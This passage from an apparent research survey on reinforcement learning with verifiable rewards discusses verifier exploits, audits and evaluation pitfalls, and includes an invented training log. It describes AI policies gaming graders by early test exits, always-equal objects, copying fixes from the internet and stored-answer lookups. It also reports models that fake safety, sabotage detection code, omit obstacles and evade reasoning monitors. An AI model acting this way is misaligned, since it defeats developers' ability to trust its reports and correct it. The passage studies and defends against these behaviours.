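| Only the format or length term rises | The policy learns the easy part | Each term's share of the total |
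| Reward stays at zero and all groups are equal | The task is too hard, or the verifier rejects everything | The extractor, using the reference solution |
| More groups in which every response is accepted | The policy has mastered the problems, or always uses an exploit | Oracle reward on those groups |
| Length changes suddenly | Padding, skipped work or unfinished answers | Share of responses cut off at the limit |

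*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends similar first checks, based on runs with one or a few processors. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

The following log is invented. Each step uses 512 responses. Every 50 steps, the policy also answers 400 other problems once each, and both the verifier and a trusted check grade the answers. The reward is 1 for an accepted answer plus 0.1 for the right format:

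| Step | Training reward | Part from format | Correct, of 400 | Accepted but wrong, of 400 | Average length in tokens | Groups with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 118 | 6 | 420 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 166 | 7 | 450 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 194 | 10 | 460 | 32% |
| 150 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 190 | 48 | 400 | 37% |
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 154 | 132 | 290 | 49% |
| 250 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 83 | 262 | 150 | 72% |

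Up to step 100, the policy improves. At step 150, correct answers have fallen by only four, which could easily be chance, but accepted errors have jumped from 10 to 48, too large a rise to plausibly be random. Accepted errors give an earlier warning than accuracy here because the policy at first uses the exploit mostly on problems it would have got wrong anyway. By step 250, the false positive rate has risen from 2% (6 of 282 wrong answers) to 83% (262 of 317).

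Designers should set the stopping rule before the run, because they may be tempted to continue once they see the reward rising. One rule is to pause when accepted errors reach 5% of the sample, or 20 of 400. If their true share were still 2.5%, as at step 100, about 0.3% of samples would reach this threshold by chance. Under this rule, the run would pause at step 150. A second sample from the same checkpoint can confirm the rise, and reading the accepted errors should reveal the exploit. After repairing the verifier, the designer should resume from step 100, because the policy at step 150 already uses the exploit in roughly one response in ten. The audits require only 400 checks for every 25,600 training responses.

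### Repairs during the Avalon-M1 run

In a much larger example, *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small organisation, in which one copy leads and hires up to eight others. Training took 200 steps and used 147 *environments*, each a set of tasks with its own tools and grader. The team audited the environments before launch, as the previous section recommends, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

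The team repeated the audit every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 work sessions each time. A program checked for impossible records, such as a session with two final results, counted sessions lost to technical failures, and searched for suspicious commands, such as attempts to read the grader's files. The team also looked for large clusters of identical scores and rebuilt the three best submissions in each environment to see what they actually did.

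These are some of the faults they fixed, with the number of repositories affected. A repository can appear in several rows:

| Fault | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed answers, criteria or hidden test names | 60 |
| Technical failures ended sessions | 49 |
| Tasks were misgraded or impossible | 34 |
| The environment blocked honest work or hid results | 23 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
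| A program passed the work to an existing tool | 15 |
| The policy could recover the solution, for example from a project's history | 14 |
| A program contained a table of stored answers | 2 |

Clusters of identical scores helped expose solutions that gave the same output for every input. In one environment, the policy had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score.

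Another grader rewarded programs for telling valid cryptographic examples from invalid ones. It multiplied a program's pass rates on the two kinds, so a program that always answered "valid" earned 1 × 0 = 0, but one that guessed by coin flip still earned 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The team fixed this in such tasks by scoring the program itself by J, the sum of the two pass rates minus 1, which gives a coin flip 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

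When the team blocked one exploit, the policy often found another. After they removed later versions of the code from a set of software repair tasks, the policy downloaded the project or the fix from the internet in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions averaged 0.58 points, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In another environment, the policy had to write a C compiler, and the grader already renamed variables in its test programs so that stored answers would not match. One submission got around this by ignoring names when it looked up answers. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best genuine compiler. Changing the programs' structure as well made 98.6% of the lookups fail, but Zarov and colleagues think the only complete fix is to use new programs for each test.

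Technical failures can also distort training if crashed sessions score 0, and the error is systematic if some kinds of work crash more often than others. The team therefore treats the handling of lost sessions as part of getting the reward right. Retrying or dropping these sessions is safer than scoring them 0.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many kinds of fault first appeared in training sessions rather than in code review. They report no comparison run without the repairs, so we can't tell how much the repairs improved the model. We also can't infer from the number of repairs how many faults remained.

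### Retraining a judge on its own mistakes

When the grader is a model judge, developers can retrain it on responses it wrongly accepted. Gupta and Joshi tested this in the study of yes-or-no judges described earlier, where half of the runs on mathematics had collapsed. They searched for short texts that made the judge approve wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten seeds, the average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the drop in the average. Retraining also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two data sets.

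However, the retrained judges were still not generally reliable. A new search found texts they accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The experiment also covers only one pairing of policy and judge. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject the cut-off beginnings of responses, which reduced its approval of empty reasoning phrases to 0.1%, but they tested it only on fixed responses. As with other repairs, a designer should also check that the retrained judge hasn't become too strict.

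### Where to spend costly checks

A designer who can run more trusted checks than monitoring requires can also use them to correct rewards. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which accepted responses to check and what reward to give when a check reveals cheating.

Li and colleagues audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted responses, until they have checked a fixed share of all accepted responses. This rule follows from the advantage formula. In a group of eight where one response cheats and seven fail, the cheating response has an advantage of +2.65. If six cheat and two fail, each cheating response has an advantage of only +0.58, and auditing the group takes six checks instead of one.

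Replacing a caught response's reward with that of an ordinary failure is not enough. In the group with one cheating response, all rewards would then be 0, and the group would no longer affect training. If accepted responses earn a and ordinary failures b, Li and colleagues instead give caught responses

2b − a

With rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty is −1. The advantage of the caught response changes from +2.65 to −2.65, so training on the group discourages cheating as strongly as it would have encouraged it.

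They tested this on programming problems from LeetCode, where a response could supply its own function for running the tests. They started from a version of Qwen3-4B that cheated in about 24% of its responses and trained it for 40 more steps. Every audit rule in the table used the penalty above and could check 33% of accepted responses:

| Which accepted responses to check | Cheating in the last ten steps |
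|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single responses at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36% to 52% |
| Groups with the fewest accepted responses first | Near zero |

The ranges cover three seeds. The successful rule also needed about half as many checks as the random rules, because fewer responses passed the weak tests once cheating had stopped.

The penalty was as important as the choice of groups. When the team audited the eight groups with the fewest accepted responses at each step but scored caught responses as ordinary failures, 46% of late responses cheated, compared with 0.04% when it applied the penalty. Checking 20% of accepted responses suppressed cheating in both seeds, but when the team checked only 10%, more than 40% of late responses cheated. This fits the analysis by Moya and colleagues, in which partial audits work only if their correction outweighs the verifier's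 pressure towards errors.

A second experiment, in the Countdown-Code environment, compared the group rule with two methods whose average update matches that of a full audit. One of them checks responses at random and enlarges each penalty to make up for the cheating it misses. With 28% of accepted responses checked, a caught response got −5.94 instead of −0.8. Both methods suppressed cheating, but their policies solved new problems at a rate 6 to 12 percentage points lower than policies trained with the group rule. A full audit came within about two points of the group rule, which used 28% as many checks. Since the full audit has the same average update as the two methods, their lower solve rates came from the randomness of their updates.

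These experiments used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, began after cheating was already common, and lasted only 40 steps. They also assumed that the trusted check makes no mistakes. The checks are aimed at groups where cheating is likely, so a designer still needs a separate random sample to estimate the error rates. In the first five steps on LeetCode, 55% to 63% of the checks found cheating, compared with 44% to 46% when the groups were chosen at random.

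The rule may also be more efficient than occasionally checking all responses with a perfect verifier. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, preventing collapse required using the perfect verifier at every second step. However, nobody has compared the two methods on the same task.

### Correcting for known error rates

Some corrections use only the verifier's error rates and don't regrade individual responses. One version, called the *backward correction*, replaces each reward r with

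r̂ = (r − α) / J

Suppose the grader accepts 10% of wrong responses (α) and rejects 20% of correct ones (β), so J = 1 − α − β = 0.7. The corrected reward is 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.1/0.7 = −0.14 for a rejected one. On average, a correct response then receives 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and a wrong one receives 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, which are the true rewards.

The correction alone has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the mean reward cancels its shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its scaling. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore either omits the division, as Dr. GRPO does, or divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. Without the division, and with the same error rates for all prompts, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the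 penalty for drifting from the starting model, but an accepted wrong answer still gets a positive advantage.

In their experiments with Dr. GRPO and random errors on GSM8K, the correction recovered between a fifth and just over half of the accuracy that Qwen3-0.6B had lost. At α = 10% and β = 20%, for example, accuracy was 69.4% without correction, 71.2% with it and 74.3% with perfect rewards. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 59.8% to 71.0% with the correction, above the 65.7% it reached with perfect rewards, so removing noise can't fully explain the gain.

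Gupta and Joshi also used two existing reward models as verifiers. One accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. With that verifier, the correction raised Llama's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. It added 2.3 to 4.5 points in the other three combinations of policy and reward model, and at most 1.5 points on programming problems. Part of these gains may depend on the training setup, which left out the usual limit on step size. They note that in a short test, restoring this limit raised the accuracy of uncorrected training by about 6 points.

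To estimate the grader's error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data and altered half of the correct answers, for example by changing numbers. A policy's real mistakes may differ from these alterations, and the estimates can become less accurate as training proceeds.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, reduce that problem by updating an estimate of the false negative rate, β, during training. A small language model rechecks answers that the rules rejected, much as TinyV does, but its verdicts are used to estimate β. Their *forward correction* needs only this rate. Weights of β for accepted responses and β − 1 for rejected ones have the required property. With the rates above, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct response then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong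 one averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Making wrong responses less likely makes correct ones more likely, so the average update points in the right direction.

Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that the forward correction was more stable when errors were frequent. Gupta and Joshi reported a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected rule with real verifiers.

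Both corrections assume that all correct responses are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong ones equally likely to be accepted. Wrong reference solutions violate this assumption. Suppose half of the reference solutions are wrong, and on those problems 20% of the policy's wrong answers match the reference. Averaged over all problems, β is 50% and α is 10%, so J is 0.4, and the backward correction without the division would multiply every update by 2.5. This strengthens useful updates on problems with correct references, but it equally strengthens the updates on the other problems, which are harmful because J is negative there.

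Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on a data set of this kind, in which half of the reference solutions were the model's own wrong answers. The correction did about as well as ordinary GRPO and scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than GRPO with a correct key. Gupta and Joshi add that the correction failed even with the true error rates, and that only rechecking the reference solutions worked. They also found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

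## Judging what the trained model learned

A developer with a well-tested grader still has to find out what the trained model learned. The model's score may have risen because it solves more problems, or only because it now puts its answers where the test checks for them. If it learned a shortcut during training, it may also use that shortcut on other tasks.

### How a strict test understates the untrained model

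Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a reward that required the answer after four hash marks. They scored the responses with two extractors. The strict one reads only the number after the marks, while the lenient one falls back on the last number in the response if the marks are missing:

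| Extractor and prompt | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, default prompt | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 |
| Lenient, default prompt | 70.8% | 75.4% | 4.6 |
| Strict, rephrased prompt | 54.4% | 74.5% | 20.1 |
| Strict, prompt with one example | 55.5% | 72.3% | 16.8 |

The untrained model could already solve most of the problems but rarely wrote the marks. Rephrasing the prompt raised its strict score by 43 points without any training.

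Two people also read a sample of the responses and judged which answer each response committed to. By their judgment, accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points, depending on how unclear cases are counted. The sample was too small to show whether the model improved at all, but it showed that the strict score overstated the improvement by at least 34 points.

The same error can make a model seem to transfer its skill to new subjects. *Same Answer, New Box* compares four released models with the 7-billion-parameter base models they came from, on multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points when answers were extracted with public code. It was 4.0 points on the same responses with an extractor that recognises an answer either in a box or in the text, so 82% of the original gain came from a change in format. When language models read the responses instead, that share was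 77%.

The measured gain from training depends on the extractor, even when all extractors are run on the same text. On one science benchmark, the gain was 30.6 points with extractors that look only for a box, 9.8 with the study's own extractor, and 1.0 with one from Qwen's evaluation code, which also accepts letters in the text. The last figure is probably the closest to the truth, because Qwen's extractor recognised correct answers by the base model that the study's own had missed.

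The 82% figure is not an estimate for any published result, because the study chose its own prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks they weren't written for. In the one larger pair with a gain to analyse, a 32-billion-parameter model and its base, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain. The base model already boxed its answers when the prompt asked for it.

### Published gains under a common test

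Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran many released models through one standard evaluation, with a tolerant answer extractor and suitable prompts for each model. These are some of the results, averaged over ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
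| The same, trained by SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| The same, trained by LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| The same, trained by Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 64.6% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained by SimpleRL-Zoo | 77.9% | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| The same, trained by Open-Reasoner-Zero | 83.9% | 19.7% | 15.7% |

The trained models scored 12 to 19 points higher on MATH-500 than their base models in the same evaluation. However, two of the three policies based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but did not improve on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the Qwen models' training data was collected. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older benchmarks. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which Hu and colleagues trained with a plain format gate and a reward for correct answers, improved on all three benchmarks.

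A gain reported on a small benchmark can also easily be due to chance. When Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated one model repeatedly with different random seeds, its scores on small competition benchmarks had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks of this size. Under their standard test, several published methods for improving a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed no significant gain.

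### Gains from random rewards

The most surprising result in this area concerns rewards that contain no information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. One gave each response 1 or 0 by the equivalent of a coin toss. Another rewarded only wrong answers, which came from problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. They measured an untrained score of 49.4% on MATH-500. The last column compares the trained policies with Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure of 64.3% for the same untrained model:

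| Reward in training | Reported gain | Final score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% | 14.2 |
| Model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5% | 12.2 |
| Selected wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% | 9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 |

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts no improvement from a random reward, because such a reward has J = 0. The gain from wrong answers is also open to doubt, because Zhu and Kang found that a published set of such answers included some correct ones.

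Other model families responded differently. OLMo2 models improved with correct rewards but changed little with spurious ones, and Llama models often got worse. Shao, Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not validate a new reward on Qwen models alone.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) questioned the size of these gains in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They compared the scores that seven popular papers reported for models before RL with official or standardised scores, and found that most of the papers had reported much lower baselines. In several cases, the model scored lower after RL than it had before RL when tested properly. They suspect that prompts, sampling settings, length limits and answer extraction account for the low baselines.

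The last column combines numbers from two test setups, which is risky. A commenter on Chandak and colleagues' LessWrong essay objected that a better test might raise the trained model's score by the same 15 points, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that both models should go through the same test, but said that the papers' trained models had not been released. The last column is therefore a pessimistic estimate. A format reward probably didn't make the model worse, but its reported gain may come entirely from repaired formatting.

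Other evidence shows that the untrained model's score is easy to change. Shao, Li and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could improve the score. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 base models improve by about 60% when the usual prompt template is left out. A training run that only steers the model towards its best way of answering could produce similar gains.

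### Three explanations for the gains

Shao, Li and colleagues attribute much of the gain from spurious rewards to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with spurious rewards, more than 90% of responses contained code. If every response contained code and accuracy on such responses stayed at 60.9%, the score would rise by 11.5 points, or about half the gain from random rewards.

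As conditional advantage predicts, rewarding the word "python" had opposite effects in two studies. It ruined the policies in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, but it improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B in experiments by Shao, Li and colleagues, because that model's code tended to accompany right answers.

According to the revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, a random reward makes a common habit more common because of *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy. GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the response was sampled. Typically, a positive advantage has no further effect once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a negative advantage has no further effect once it falls below 0.8.

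Suppose random rewards make the advantage +1 or −1 equally often. While the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the two cancel on average. Above 1.2, only negative advantages still affect the update, so on average it pushes the token's probability back down. Below 0.8, only positive advantages do, so on average it pushes the probability up. A token that started at a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, but it can fall below the lower one. The average update can therefore only push its probability up, which makes common choices more common.

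Shao, Li and colleagues did not see the same rise in accuracy and use of code within 650 steps in runs without clipping. But further runs with other random seeds varied widely, and some improved by chance.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. It attributes the gains to model strength. A model that is usually right produces few wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce, so training on random rewards does it less harm.

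A third explanation is *contamination*, meaning the benchmark's problems or answers were in the model's original training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could complete the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards improved the model steadily. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

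Contamination fits Shao, Li and colleagues' AIME results fairly well, but it can't be the whole explanation. Random rewards raised the 2024 score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which the model can't have memorised, correct rewards did clearly better, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards could also improve OLMo-2 on synthetic problems that didn't exist when it was trained.

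They compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training on general text and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to add more specialised data. Both versions learned from exactly the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each:

| Source of the responses | Version in training | Initial accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
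|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Since the responses and rewards were identical, the number of wrong responses rewarded by accident can't explain why the later version gained more. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can make rarely used skills more accessible, and that the starting model determines which skills are there.

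The table also shows why the best run is a misleading summary. The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5-point average. The other 15 runs in that row gained less than half a point on average. The gain in the last row doesn't depend on a single run, since the other 15 still averaged about 12 points.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Each explanation could also be partly right. Clipping might strengthen a habit in one model while memorised answers inflate that model's score on an old benchmark. For someone designing a reward, the dispute matters less than the result that started it, which makes a large gain by a Qwen model on MATH-500 weak evidence that the reward taught it mathematics.

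### Controls that separate these possibilities

Gupta and Joshi's recommended protocol for reporting results includes several controls against these errors. Together with the re-evaluations above, it suggests these comparisons:

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Score stored responses with a second extractor | Does the gain depend on where the answer appears? |
| Have people or an independent judge read a sample | Did the committed answers improve? |
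| Sample many responses from the untrained model | Could it already solve these problems? |
| Train with a format-only reward | How much does the model gain from format alone? |
| Train with a random reward | Does it improve without any information about correctness? |
| Train a model from another family | Does the result depend on one model's history? |
| Test on problems newer than the model | Could it have memorised the answers? |

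A designer can start with the first three, which need no further training, and may be able to stop there if the gain disappears under a second extractor. The runs with format-only and random rewards should use the same prompts and number of steps as the main run. In Shao, Li and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points on MATH-500. That difference is better evidence for the value of the answer key than the full 29.1-point gain.

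*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compared a method that rewards a model's confidence in its own answer with a baseline that rewards only the answer's format. The method usually did better than the baseline, but sometimes did no better or slightly worse. Without the baseline, any gains from learning the format would have looked like better reasoning.

Sampling the untrained model many times tests the common claim that training created a new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved them in 23.5% of single attempts and solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. Training had made the model more likely to produce correct solutions that it could already produce. That can still be useful, since users rarely request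 many answers to the same question.

The same work also includes evidence that reinforcement learning can teach more than format. In another experiment, most changes in formatting features occurred within the first 50 steps, but lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for 2,000 more steps. A short run can therefore appear to teach only format even if a longer one would make the model better at mathematics.

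### When a rewarded habit spreads

A policy can carry a rewarded habit into situations where the habit is wrong. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B put its answer after hash marks 95% of the time when a prompt asked for that. Chang, Zhang and Wu then rewarded it for putting answers in a box. In four of five runs, it followed the request for hash marks 35 to 74 percentage points less often, nearly always because it wrote a box instead. A test that asked for boxes would have missed this drop. In the fifth run, it followed the request slightly more often.

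A habit of cheating could do more damage if it spread to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, models that learned to rewrite a test later cheated on other programming problems. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for effects far outside programming.

Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents. One trick makes a program exit before the tests run, with a code that signals success. Another returns an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The researchers then trained the model on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

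The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with earning a reward. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When simply asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be safe in half of its responses. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

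Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced the effect with open models and software. Their work matters because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's environments or model.

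Because the researchers planted the tricks, their experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often a model would find such tricks by itself or how a model that did would behave. They also chose vulnerable environments, which made cheating more likely than in a carefully audited training run. However, models can encounter test-passing tricks in ordinary web text, and the policy in the Avalon-M1 run found many exploits that its developers had not planted.

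What a model learns from a shortcut may also depend on the kind of shortcut. Exiting before the tests run is obviously dishonest, and a pretrained model has probably seen it in descriptions of dishonest people. Padding an answer to satisfy a vague rubric is less clearly wrong, and many of the incorrect programs that passed Zhang's leaky test suites were honest mistakes. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that every false positive makes a model malicious.

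### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested *inoculation prompting*, a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. They added a line to the training prompt presenting reward hacking as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

One explanation is that a model learns something different about itself when it cheats with permission. If the prompt forbids cheating or doesn't mention it, reinforcing it may also reinforce other behaviour that the model associates with a dishonest character. If the prompt allows cheating, it is a way to follow instructions. Training rewards the same programs in both cases, so the verifier's verdicts alone don't determine what the model learns.

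Giving a model permission to cheat during training doesn't fix the reward specification. A policy that earns its reward by making the tests exit early hasn't learned to write the program, whether or not it had permission. The result also doesn't show that a model will stop cheating once the permission is removed. Anthropic therefore uses the technique as a backup in case some reward hacking gets past its other measures.

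### Evidence from deployed models

Some of the test results that developers publish for their released models concern behaviour that a faulty reward could have caused. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions.

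A reward based only on whether a report looks complete could teach a model to leave out such obstacles. But the model could also have learned this from human writing, or the test prompts could have made the obstacle seem unimportant. OpenAI's results don't distinguish between these causes. To attribute the behaviour to the specification, someone would have to train two copies of the model with graders that differ only in how they treat unreported obstacles. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial model, and they usually don't know how its developer rewarded it.

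A falling rate of misconduct is just as hard to interpret. The developer may have repaired its graders, or the model may have recognised the test. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs that the model knew it was under evaluation and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitors that read its reasoning. Tests of deployed models can still show that a problem survived training and how often it occurs under the test's conditions. They can also affect what a company releases. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

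Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, sees a much larger danger in the same kind of training. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He argues that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. On this view, a more capable model would find more ways to get a high score, including ways its developers can't recognise.

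MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment supports one step of this argument, since learning to cheat on tests changed how their model behaved elsewhere. But it also supports a reply, because the wider misbehaviour depended on conditions that developers can change, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers changed one line of the prompt. Many policies in other studies never exploited the faults in their verifiers, and most of those that did learned a narrow trick, such as listing train labels or adding a favoured word. To get from such tricks to a takeover, a model would have to pursue control across many situations and be able to defeat the people trying to stop it.

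Christiano could answer that most of these experiments used small models, whose failure to find an exploit is weak evidence about what stronger ones will do. Huang and colleagues suspected this when their policy failed to discover that its verifier accepted gibberish. The experiments can't settle a forecast about takeover, but they could test the disputed step, which is whether stronger models that discover their own shortcuts also misbehave more widely, without planted hints and despite careful graders. If they do, the reply to Christiano is much weaker.
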